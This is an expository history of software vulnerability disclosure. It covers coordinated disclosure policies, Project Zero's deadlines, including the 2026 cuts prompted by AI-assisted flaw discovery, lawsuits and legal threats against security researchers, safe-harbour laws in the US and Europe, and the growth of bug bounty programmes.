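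### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

Some vendors wrote rules for themselves. In *The Realities of Disclosure*, Morgenstern and Parker (2002) complained that a consortium Microsoft had begun to assemble would bar its members from discussing a flaw for 30 days. They called this "limited disclosure" and thought the companies called it responsible in order to mislead people. In September 2002 Microsoft, Oracle, @stake and several other firms formed the Organization for Internet Safety. Cencini and colleagues note that the group didn't invite researchers or end users to join. Under its 2004 guidelines, vendors were to acknowledge a report within seven days and update the finder weekly. But nobody was to issue an advisory until a remedy existed, and for 30 days after that only defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, were to see the exploit.

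Security firms had their own interests. One member, ISS, promised to tell its paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the vendor, though without technical details. Shepherd pointed out that an attacker could buy a subscription too.

In 2010 Microsoft replaced the disputed term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". It still expected finders to report flaws privately and wait for the patch. But according to Duo, Microsoft now accepted that someone should publish an advisory with limited details if the vendor didn't respond, which Culp had not allowed for. The new policy still had no fixed deadline, so a vendor that kept responding could take its time over the patch.

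Microsoft also worked on an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, which appeared in 2014. It covers how vendors should receive reports from outsiders, how they should pass on information about fixes, and what that information should contain. A company with no experience of hackers could follow it and show its lawyers and customers that accepting hackers' reports was normal business. The standard is addressed to vendors, so finders still decide how long to wait before publishing.

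Katie Moussouris told The Record in *The nature of bug bounty programs is changing* that only the people responsible for the code should know about a flaw before there is a patch. She therefore objected when China in 2021 required companies to report flaws to the government within days, and when the European Union proposed that vendors report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The EU has since adopted that law. She argued that anyone who steals such a report learns where to look for the flaw, even if the report contains no technical details.

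### What a deadline does to a vendor's sums

A vendor's interests differ from its customers'. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang explain in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) that vendors save money by delaying patches, and that some quietly fix a flaw in the next version without patching the current one. An example with invented figures shows why this can be rational.

Suppose a vendor learns of a flaw that its next version, due in three months, will remove anyway. Patching the current version would cost $300,000. If attackers exploit the flaw before then, they will cause $10 million in damage. The vendor would bear 20% of that, perhaps through refunds and lost sales, and its users would bear the rest.

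| | Flaw stays secret | Flaw is public and unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation in the quarter | 5% | 60% |
| Expected damage to everyone | $500,000 | $6 million |
| Vendor's part of that damage | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| Cost of a patch | $300,000 | $300,000 |

If the flaw stays secret, the vendor saves $200,000 by waiting, even though a patch would prevent $500,000 of expected damage. It would write the patch unprompted only if it bore more than 60% of the damage, or if the chance of exploitation rose above 15%. If the finder promises to publish in a few weeks whatever happens, the vendor's expected loss without a patch rises to $1.2 million. The patch costs $300,000, so the vendor writes it. Rain forest puppy's rule would not have had this effect, because the vendor could have satisfied it with an email every five days.

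The threat only works if vendors believe it, so the finder must sometimes carry it out, and then users suffer. Silence costs $500,000 per flaw on average. A strict deadline costs $300,000 when the vendor meets it and $6 million when it doesn't, so with these figures it does less damage than silence only if fewer than about 3.5% of vendors miss it. The real threshold is probably higher, since a vendor that is a week late exposes its users for a week rather than a quarter. On the other hand, the example ignores that many users are slow to install patches.

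### Project Zero and the evidence on patch speed

Vendors patch faster once a flaw is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Gal-Or and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, add that larger vendors and those with more competitors also tend to patch faster.

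The comparison is observational, and flaws that become public may differ from those that stay private in ways that also affect how fast vendors fix them. It also measures the effect of publishing, whereas a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before anyone publishes.

Google tested the threat of publication on a large scale. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks full-time for unknown flaws in any company's software, and gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw before the team published it. Early in 2015 the team angered Microsoft by publishing a Windows flaw two days before the company was due to patch it. That February Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled. It also reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws it had found, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since October 2014, the share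 was 95%.

The team changed its rules again in 2020, when it began to hold back details for the full 90 days even if the vendor patched the flaw sooner. It hoped vendors would use the extra time to write more thorough patches and get them to users. In 2021 it adopted a "90 + 30" policy, under which it held back the details for another 30 days so that users could install the patch, but only if the vendor had released one within the first 90.

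In 2022 Ryan Schoen of Project Zero published fuller figures on flaws the team had reported from 2019 to 2021. Of the 346 fixes counted, vendors made 294 within 90 days, 34 in the grace period and 18 later. Fixes took 61 days on average, ranging from 25 for the Linux kernel to 109 for Oracle, with Microsoft at 83. The overall average fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

So about 5% of fixes came after the deadline and grace period, near the break-even point in the invented example. Schoen's figures are good evidence that large vendors can work to a deadline, but they don't prove that the deadline made vendors faster. Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors who received the same reports without a deadline, and vendors were getting better at automatic updates in the same years. Most of the reports also went to Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, which have far more engineers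 than an ordinary software company or a volunteer project. A vendor might also take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

### Negotiation or capture

*The regimes of ethical hacking* (Bozzini, 2025) divides this history into three regimes, each with its own moral project. In the full disclosure regime, hackers treated companies as adversaries and published flaws to make them improve. In the responsible or coordinated disclosure regime, the two sides wrote standards and policies for working together. Under bug bounties, companies began to buy reports, which turned flaws partly into commodities and ethical hacking partly into gig work. Each regime built on existing practices. Bozzini argues that these changes came from complicated dealings between hackers and companies, shaped by wider social trends, and not simply from companies co-opting hackers.

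The policies of 2000 to 2002 largely support his claim. Wysopal, under his hacker name Weld Pond, helped rain forest puppy with the first RFPolicy, as did Cooper and the moderator of Bugtraq. When Wysopal and Christey wrote their draft, they thanked rain forest puppy for his comments, along with Culp and Ranum, who had both denounced publishing exploits. The demand for regular updates passed from a hacker's personal policy into the draft and then into the vendors' guidelines. Companies got a period of silence and, often, advisories without exploits, in return for giving hackers credit and prompt replies.

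The companies still had more power in these negotiations. Microsoft was a client of Wysopal's employer, and the Organization for Internet Safety excluded researchers altogether. In 2004 it would have been fair to say that vendors had captured the process, because their guidelines had dropped the finder's right to publish an unpatched flaw. CERT/CC preserved that right, and Google's Project Zero later made such publication routine. Pressure from hackers wasn't enough to achieve this without Google, one of the richest companies in the world, holding other companies to a deadline.

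### Shorter deadlines in the age of AI

In November 2026 Project Zero decided that 90 days was too long. Natalie Silvanovich gives the reasons in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Large language models help attackers find flaws, so somebody else, perhaps a criminal, is now more likely to discover a flaw that a researcher has just reported. They also help attackers turn a patch into an exploit, and Silvanovich thinks vendors should assume, as a rough approximation, that this takes no time. The additional 30 days were meant to give users time to install a patch before attackers understood the flaw, but she now thinks they create a false sense of secrecy.

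Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it could no longer negotiate each time over whether a patch was complete or a grace period applied. The new policy replaces much of this negotiation with a fixed deadline. The team will publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not there is a patch (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

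Anthropic followed three days later. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it cut the disclosure deadline for flaws it reports from 90 days to 30 if they are of high or critical severity, and to 45 otherwise. The new deadlines take effect in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the same main reason for the change, which is that AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw.

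The invented example shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose AI raised the chance that attackers exploit a secret flaw from 5% to 12% a quarter. The vendor would still prefer to wait, because its expected loss would be $240,000 and the patch costs $300,000. But silence would cost everyone combined $1.2 million. A strict deadline would be better than silence even if almost one vendor in six missed it. Each week of delay would also cost users more, which is an argument for a shorter deadline as well as a stricter one.

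At the speeds Schoen measured, the average vendor would have taken twice as long as a 30-day deadline allows, and only the Linux kernel's developers would have met it comfortably. Vendors will also have to handle many more reports at once. When CERT/CC held that nothing shorter than 45 days would help, it assumed that attackers were not already exploiting the flaw, and Silvanovich thinks vendors can no longer count on that. She also wants vendors to get patches onto users' machines faster, or to protect users otherwise until the patch arrives, because users could remain exposed even if a vendor met every deadline.

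## From lawsuits to safe harbours

A researcher could follow every disclosure policy of the early 2000s and still end up in court, because a vendor that disliked her findings could ignore the policies and sue. In the United States, two federal laws gave vendors ample grounds to do so, and a researcher could break either law without harming anyone.

### Two broad laws

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984. The current text, published on govinfo, makes it a crime to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorization and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to "exceed authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain information that one is not entitled to. Protected computers include any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even outside the United States, so the term covers practically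 everything on the Internet. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain. The Act does not define "authorization".

The researcher who gets past an online shop's login page and moves between two of her own accounts has arguably committed this offence, even though she saw no customer's data. The shop can also sue her if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. Losses under the Act include the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage, so a shop that hires investigators may reach $5,000 even if they find she did no harm. The subsection that allows such suits bars claims for negligent software design, so the shop's customers cannot use it to sue whoever wrote the faulty page.

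Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Congress was thinking of pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too. A researcher who bypasses the lock on her own car's software to look for flaws may therefore break the law, even if she makes no copies for anyone.

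Congress did include an exception for security testing, but it applies only if the owner or operator of the computer has given permission and the tester breaks no other law, including the CFAA. A separate exception for encryption research requires a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts applying it must consider whether the researcher is studying, employed or trained in the field, and whether she told the copyright owner what she found. These factors would favour a professor over a self-taught hacker from Bugtraq.

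### Threats without a verdict

The music industry threatened Edward Felten even though he was a professor of computer science at Princeton. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, invited the public to try to remove the watermarks it was considering for digital music. Watermarks are hidden signals that a player can detect but a listener is not supposed to hear. Felten's team, from Princeton, Rice and Xerox, succeeded and wrote a paper about it for an academic workshop.

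In a polite letter, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) accepted that the team wanted to keep SDMI from adopting a flawed system. But he argued that the contest's online agreement allowed people to attack the sample files but not to publish what they learned, and that one of the watermarks was already in commercial use. He said publication could therefore expose the team to action under the DMCA, and asked them to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked.

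The team withdrew the paper. Felten read out a statement at the workshop explaining that the authors didn't want to expose themselves, their employers or the organisers to litigation (Interesting People, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2001). They then joined USENIX, an association that publishes such research, in asking a court to declare that they had a First Amendment right to publish. The industry promised not to sue if they presented the work at a USENIX conference that August. Government lawyers told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls, and in November the judge dismissed the case.

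The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced the end of the dispute in *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). Felten said there that he would have preferred a ruling he could enforce, but would take the government and the industry at their word. His team had published its work, but the next researcher to get such a letter had no precedent to rely on. Felten also pointed out on the Politech mailing list that a company that allows an attack presumably can't sue over it afterwards, but that the DMCA lets anyone injured by a violation sue, including other companies.

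Other researchers became more cautious, especially after the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in July 2001, just after he spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON. His employer sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. A jury acquitted the employer in December 2002. According to EFF's *Unintended Consequences*, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson refused to publish a major flaw in Intel's video encryption because he often travelled to the United States, and at least one member of Felten's team left the field. A graduate student who found security holes in the copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs spent several weeks consulting lawyers before he published, while millions of customers remained at risk. EFF's list shows that some researchers kept quiet about flaws that mattered to ordinary users, but it can't show how many were deterred, because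 EFF was campaigning against the law and collected only cases that supported its argument.

In April 2002, Adriel Desautels and Kevin Finisterre of SnoSoft, a small research group, told Hewlett-Packard (HP) that they had found 22 vulnerabilities in Tru64, its version of Unix. They hoped HP would hire them to look for more. According to *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce* (Zetter, 2002), HP asked them to draft a contract, published information on 17 flaws three weeks later, including some that SnoSoft had found, and then accused SnoSoft of extortion. Desautels said he had always meant to hand over the findings for free, but admitted that he had explained himself badly.

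A hacker called Phased, who worked with SnoSoft, was furious and posted an exploit for Tru64 on Bugtraq. It attacked a program called su and, according to InternetNews' *HP Backs Down on DMCA Threat*, might let an intruder run instructions with full control of the machine. SnoSoft said it had not approved the release, but HP wrote to the group, citing computer crime law and the DMCA and warning of fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. Levang (2002) called this one of the first attempts to use the DMCA over computer security. Using a copyright law was strange because nobody had accused Phased of copying anything.

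SnoSoft complied with HP's demand to remove the exploit, but the letter reached the journalist Declan McCullagh, the group recounts in *Snosoft replies to HP's recanting of DMCA nasty threats* (McCullagh, 2002). HP employees and outsiders emailed the chief executive to complain. Within a week HP had withdrawn the threat and promised never to use the DMCA to stifle research. The Register's *HP withdraws DMCA threat* (2002) compared this retreat to Adobe's over Sklyarov. SnoSoft's website, which used to get about 1,500 hits a week, got nearly a million.

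HP had drawn far more attention to its flaws than Phased had. Desautels decided that in future SnoSoft would send its findings to CERT/CC and let the centre deal with the vendor, which would also keep the report separate from any sales pitch. The same week, Richard Clarke, the White House's adviser on cybersecurity, told the Black Hat conference that its attendees had an obligation to find flaws in commercial software. Bradner (2002) reports in *Good guys wearing black hats* that Clarke wanted them to tell the vendor first, or the government if the vendor wasn't interested, and suggested that new laws might be needed to protect hackers who acted in good faith. Twenty years later, federal prosecutors adopted a policy to protect such hackers.

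### Stopping a talk

Michael Lynn's dispute with Cisco showed that a company could silence a researcher without using either of these laws. Lynn, who worked for the security firm ISS, had found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the Internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but he thought it had done far too little to make its customers upgrade. ISS approved his talk for the July 2005 Black Hat conference, then withdrew its approval. Shortly before the conference, Cisco sent temporary workers to cut his slides out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

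Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference the same day. His lawyer, Granick (2005), lists their claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*. ISS claimed copyright in the slides and accused Lynn of breaking his confidentiality agreement. Cisco claimed copyright in the snippets of code he had shown, and accused him of stealing its trade secrets by reverse engineering its software. Californian law allows people to discover trade secrets this way, but Cisco's licence forbade it. The question was therefore whether a company could use a licence to take away a right that the legislature had granted.

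No judge answered it, because the parties settled within 24 hours. Granick thought Cisco's case was weak, but Lynn could end it by agreeing to things he was mostly willing to do anyway. She concluded that the legal system "can often be more strategy than justice". The injunction he accepted barred him from distributing the presentation and, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco, Black Hat litigation comes to a close*, from speaking again at Black Hat or at that week's DEF CON. *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005) recounts that two FBI agents came to the conference hours after the settlement and asked questions. Neither Cisco's lawyers nor ISS's had known about the investigation, and a settlement with the companies could not end it.

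In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it objected only to Lynn ignoring "established industry practices" for responsible disclosure, not to his finding a flaw. No such practices were generally agreed on in 2005, and a patch for the flaw had existed for months when Lynn described it. In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Black Hat's founder, Moss (2005), credited the talk with getting thousands of routers patched, though he was a defendant and gave no source for the figure. He also complained of three months of legal bills and warned that companies that punished researchers for disclosing flaws would drive them to publish anonymously.

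eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005) reported that by November Lynn had a job at Juniper, Cisco's main rival. At the next Black Hat, Cisco threw a party to show researchers that it wanted to work with them. According to a report on the mailing list Information Security News, Lynn and some friends got in without an invitation and posed in front of the Cisco sign, and Cisco's staff took it well.

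In 2008 a judge finally ruled on whether a conference talk could be a computer crime. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, Russell Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had found that they could reprogram a Boston subway ticket to hold up to $655.36, and they planned to explain this at DEF CON on Sunday 10 August. The transit authority sued them under the CFAA, part of which forbids transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" to intentionally damage a computer. At a special hearing on the Saturday, Judge Douglas Woodlock accepted that the talk would count as a transmission and lost fares as damage, according to the Digital Media Law Project. He barred the students for ten days from helping anyone attack the fare system, so they missed their slot.

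Granick, who had moved to EFF, was one of the students' lawyers, according to Open Casebook's *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (2008). On 19 August another judge, George O'Toole, lifted the order and refused the authority's request for a five-month ban, MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2008) reported. Slashdot's *MIT Students' Gag Order Lifted* (2008) summarises his two reasons: the students meant to speak to people, not transmit anything between computers, and the authority had not shown that they had caused $5,000 of damage. He did not rule on free speech, and his decision did not bind other courts.

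According to EFF, the students had voluntarily given the authority a 30-page analysis of its weaknesses. The authority later dropped the suit, and that December the two sides agreed that the students would help improve the system. The authority could have had their help in August without paying for a lawsuit. For researchers, the timing mattered most, because the weekend order had cancelled the talk even though a second judge thought the order mistaken. In 2003, the education software company Blackboard had similarly obtained an order against two students, at a hearing they could not attend, the day before they were due to speak.

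### Protection in pieces

Legal protection arrived slowly, and each piece covered a different danger. Under Section 1201, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. Security researchers asked for one in 2003, and the Copyright Office turned them down. In 2006, after the scandal over Sony BMG's discs, they got one, but EFF complained that it covered only copy protection on CDs. In 2015 the acting Librarian, David Mao, granted a much broader exemption for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars, medical implants and voting machines. His successor, Carla Hayden, renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2024, extending it in 2018 to software on almost any kind of machine. The 2024 exemption runs until October 2027, but the Librarian refused a similar request for AI research.

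The researcher with the car can now bypass its lock to look for flaws. If the software runs on someone else's computer, she still needs permission from the computer's owner or operator. The exemption lifts only the ban on bypassing locks, so she cannot rely on it to give other people her tool. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* warns that the permanent exemptions are just as specific.

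The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Granick had pointed out in 2005 that some courts treated a breach of a website's terms or an employer's rules as exceeding authorized access, which made breaking a contract a crime. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own password to look up a licence plate for money. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database he searched, whatever his reason. The majority observed that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on her work computer might be a criminal.

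The court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. The ruling helps a researcher who uses her own account in ways the site's owner dislikes, but probably not the researcher who got past the shop's login page, because a login page is about as clear a gate as a website can have.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline CFAA cases where the evidence showed that the defendant had intended and carried out good-faith security research. To meet its definition, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that class of product or its users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from a company does not qualify. The department took this definition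 from the section 1201 exemption in copyright law.

That October HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, used the same definition in a standard safe harbour that its clients could adopt. An organisation that adopts it declares good-faith research on its systems to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. The organisation cannot withdraw the protection retroactively, or decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. If it and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The declaration matters more than a promise not to sue, because "without authorization" is part of the CFAA offence, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it if the owner had given permission in advance.

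| Protection | Who has to respect it | What it leaves exposed | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 exemption | Anyone suing or prosecuting over a bypassed lock | Sharing tools, the CFAA, breach of contract, foreign law | A court |
| *Van Buren* | Every US court that applies the CFAA | Entry with no permission at all, state and foreign law, copyright and contract claims | Nobody, since motive is not part of the test |
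| 2022 charging policy | Federal prosecutors, until the department changes it | Civil suits, state and foreign prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| HackerOne's safe harbour | The organisation that adopts it | Suits by other companies, research on their systems, foreign law | The organisation and the researcher, guided by common practice |

Felten's worry about third parties therefore still applies. If the shop keeps its accounts on another firm's computers, the shop's permission may not cover those computers. A bounty without a clear safe harbour may also be worse than none, because it invites people to take a legal risk. In 2017 Finisterre, who had been involved in the HP affair, told the Chinese drone maker DJI that it had left customers' personal information open to the Internet. DJI had recently opened a bug bounty and first offered him $30,000. Cybereason's *Why aren't there more bug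 bounty programs?* recounts that DJI then decided the exposed servers were out of scope, called him a hacker and threatened legal action. Finisterre gave up the money and published his findings.

Companies also have selfish reasons to adopt a safe harbour. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws treat unauthorized access as a sign of a data breach, which a company may have to report. A company that has authorized the research may not have to tell regulators that a well-meaning researcher saw some of its data. By January 2026 HackerOne was enabling the safe harbour by default for new clients and had added a separate one for AI research.

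### Prosecutors and statutes in Europe

Dutch prosecutors set out their position nine years before the US Justice Department. Since 2013 the Netherlands has combined national guidance on coordinated disclosure with a letter from its Public Prosecution Service explaining when to pursue a hacker who reports a flaw. Prosecutors consider whether the hacker served the public interest, went further than necessary, could have used a less intrusive method, and followed the disclosure rules. *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2024) describes a hacker who went further than necessary. He said he had broken into a hospital's systems for ethical reasons, but he admitted returning more than once out of curiosity, and he had looked at celebrities' records.

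The Dutch approach can adapt to odd cases, but the researcher finds out whether he stayed within bounds only after he has acted. Belgium put its rules in a statute in 2023. A researcher there commits no offence, even if the target never agreed to the test, provided that he

- has no intent to defraud or cause harm,
- tells the target about the flaw no later than he tells the national cybersecurity centre,
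- does only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm it, and
- publishes nothing without the centre's agreement.

This is stronger protection than any American researcher has, because it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill or a prosecutor's discretion. But the last condition means that a Belgian who wants immunity has to give up the threat of publication that made disclosure deadlines work, and hope that the centre will put pressure on a slow vendor instead.

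Lithuania's 2021 law sets conditions on what researchers do, not on their intentions. They must not compromise data or try to break passwords, must stop once they have found the flaw, and must report it within 24 hours. Researchers can check each condition in advance, but the rule against trying passwords also excludes some honest tests. In France, people who report a flaw in good faith only to the national security agency can expect it to keep their names confidential and not to report them to prosecutors, but they have no general immunity. Italy had no special rule when Fiorinelli and Zucca wrote. They found only one Italian judgment on the subject, from 2019, which cleared a hacker because he had reported the flaw promptly and repeatedly, but gave no clear legal basis.

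These differences matter because a researcher in Antwerp can easily test a server in Milan. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, requires each of them to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability reports. It only encourages them, in a non-binding recital, to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers. Some have gone further, including Portugal, which in December 2025 added an exemption to its cybercrime law for researchers who report at once and seek no gain beyond their normal pay.

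The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting on 11 September 2026. From December 2027 they must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure and an address for reports. Researchers will therefore know where to send reports, but the Act gives them no immunity from national criminal law.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and, as Parliament passed it, contains no defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one for people who find and share vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. Until one is in force, a British researcher has to rely on the owner's permission or on prosecutors deciding that a prosecution is not in the public interest.

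### Whether the law led

In the United States the law mostly followed practice. HP renounced the DMCA in 2002 because of angry emails, and Cisco was courting hackers within a year of suing one, though neither company had lost in court. By the time the Justice Department published its charging policy, large companies had been inviting and crediting outside researchers for years, so prosecutors had little reason to punish such researchers. The Librarian's broad exemption of 2015 is the best counterexample, since many car and medical device manufacturers were still hostile to uninvited testing. The Justice Department and HackerOne later used the exemption's definition of good faith, so by then the law was also shaping practice.

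The Dutch and Belgian rules did more to lead company practice. The Dutch prosecutors' letter came when many companies had no disclosure policy, and it gave them and their lawyers a reason to write one. Belgium protects researchers even from companies that have never agreed to the research. Voluntary safe harbours cover only companies that have already decided to listen to researchers, but researchers most need protection when they find a flaw at a company that has not.

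## How bug bounties created a paid occupation

A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action by the companies they report flaws to, but they still work unpaid unless someone buys their findings. In 2000, rain forest puppy's disclosure policy strongly discouraged payment, but by 2016 the US Defense Department was paying outsiders to attack its websites.

### The first buyers

In 1983 the software firm Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Few companies copied the idea, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021), an oral history of bug bounties. In 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security flaws found in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser.

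The next important buyer didn't make the software at all. In 2002 iDefense, which sold warnings about security threats, began paying outsiders for flaws in other companies' products. It reported each flaw to the vendor, and its subscribers learned of the danger early. To find sellers, its staff went through Bugtraq and Full Disclosure and emailed people who had posted advisories there. One of them, Pedram Amini, became the first employee to check what came in. Some of the early submissions were hardly worth testing, he recalls, but iDefense kept paying to show that the offer was real, and better ones followed. In 2005 TippingPoint, which sold equipment for blocking attacks, started a similar scheme called the Zero Day Initiative. (A zero-day is a flaw for which the vendor has no patch, usually because it doesn't know of the flaw.)

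Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. Volunteers wrote much of its code, and some people there asked why a stranger should get money for a bug when nobody paid for a new feature. Lucas Adamski, who directed Mozilla's security engineering, answered that an underground market for flaws already existed, but no one would buy an unsolicited feature.

Most vendors still paid nothing for bug reports, and Charlie Miller's experience shows how that could leave their users exposed. Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007 at the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver, let the first person to break into a laptop keep it. One year Miller arrived with two exploits for Apple's Safari browser, but the rules let him win only once. He saw little point in giving Apple the other exploit, so he kept it and won with it the following year. In the meantime, anyone else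 who found the same flaw could have used it against Safari's users.

At CanSecWest in 2009, Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov wrote "No More Free Bugs" on a piece of cardboard and held it up in front of the audience. They complained that vendors paid their own employees for the same work that outside researchers did for free.

### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

Google opened a bounty for Chrome in 2010. Chris Evans, who led the browser's security, says the hardest part was working out how a large corporation could pay individuals. Facebook followed in 2011, and the launch of its bounty is the closest thing to an experiment from those years. Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* quotes Alex Rice, who was then at Facebook. The company had hired security firms to attack its site every week for a year, and the 52 tests had found about 80 flaws. Rice felt confident enough to launch the bounty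 on a Friday, and by Monday morning he had about 300 confirmed flaws. The hired testers had gone first and had presumably removed the easy ones, so the comparison may understate the difference. However, Rice was recalling these figures years later, when he ran a company that sold bounties.

Microsoft held out longest against paying for flaws. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that it would never do so as long as he worked there. Katie Moussouris wanted the company to pay and had to argue against her superiors. While Microsoft still refused, Evans paid $5,000 from Google's budget for a flaw in Windows, because a hunter had used it as one step in an attack on Chrome. In 2011 Moussouris persuaded Microsoft to offer a $200,000 prize for a new method of defence, pointing out that its marketing department spent more than $100,000 on a single party for hackers. The company opened bounties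 in June 2013, including one that paid up to $11,000 for flaws in a preview version of Internet Explorer. Choosing a preview meant that Microsoft didn't have to outbid brokers, who had no interest in a product that few people used yet.

Most companies lacked the staff to do any of this. Casey Ellis, an Australian security consultant, asked his clients why they didn't put up a web page inviting anyone online to attack them. They told him they didn't trust hackers, couldn't handle the correspondence, might not be able to fix everything and didn't know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. He registered the name Bugcrowd that night. Rice co-founded HackerOne, also in 2012, with three Dutch testers who had found a flaw in each of 100 technology companies and tried, with very little success, to report them all.

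In the spring of 2016 HackerOne ran Hack the Pentagon, in which 1,410 people registered to test five public websites of the US Defense Department. They found 138 valid flaws. The trial cost about $150,000, half of which went to the hackers. Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that a conventional audit would have cost over $1 million, though his figure was a guess. The trial made it harder for company lawyers to call bounties reckless.

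### What happens to a report

Suppose the online shop with the faulty login page runs its bounty through HackerOne. The researcher first reads the scope to see whether it covers the login page and this kind of flaw. Staying within scope can be hard because modern sites are connected to one another. One hunter complained to academic interviewers that a permitted site sent traffic to forbidden ones when he tested it.

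She then writes the report. In May 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, asked for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could actually achieve. A report that only explains what a flaw "could lead to" is incomplete.

A triager, who may work for the platform or the shop, follows her steps. If the attack works, he looks for an earlier report of the same flaw. Bounties normally pay only the first finder, so she gets nothing if someone else reported it the day before. Until the shop repairs the page, other people can find the same flaw and do the same unpaid work. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, put the median time to resolve a report on HackerOne at 52 days.

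If her report is the first, the triager or the shop's engineers rate the flaw's severity, and the shop's bounty table sets the payment for that rating. On HackerOne, she can ask the platform to mediate if she thinks the rating is too low. She usually can't bypass the triager by complaining elsewhere. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* is a polite refusal for support staff to send to people who try. After the flaw is fixed, she may publish an account of it if the shop's rules allow.

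The platform handles payments abroad, supplies standard terms and scores the quality of each hunter's past reports. It can hide a hunter's name from the client, but Rice says HackerOne won't hide it from the police. It also lets companies choose whom to invite. According to Sridhar and Ng, a public programme on HackerOne attracts 3.5 times as many hackers as a private one but about ten times as many invalid reports. In the latest count they cite, 79% of programmes were private.

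Companies pay platforms largely to handle triage for them, but hunters surveyed about 13 platform features valued triage least and easy payment most. Evans thinks bounties go wrong when hackers can speak only to a response team and not to the engineers who wrote the code.

### What the money buys

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, was the first careful estimate of whether bounties were worth the money. It covered about three years of public records for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Mozilla $570,000 for 190, or roughly $1,160 per flaw in Chrome and $3,000 in Firefox. In each browser, about a quarter of the flaws fixed in released versions came through the bounty. The bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. The paper estimated that employing one security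 researcher would cost about $500 a day, and one employee would be very unlikely to find as many flaws.

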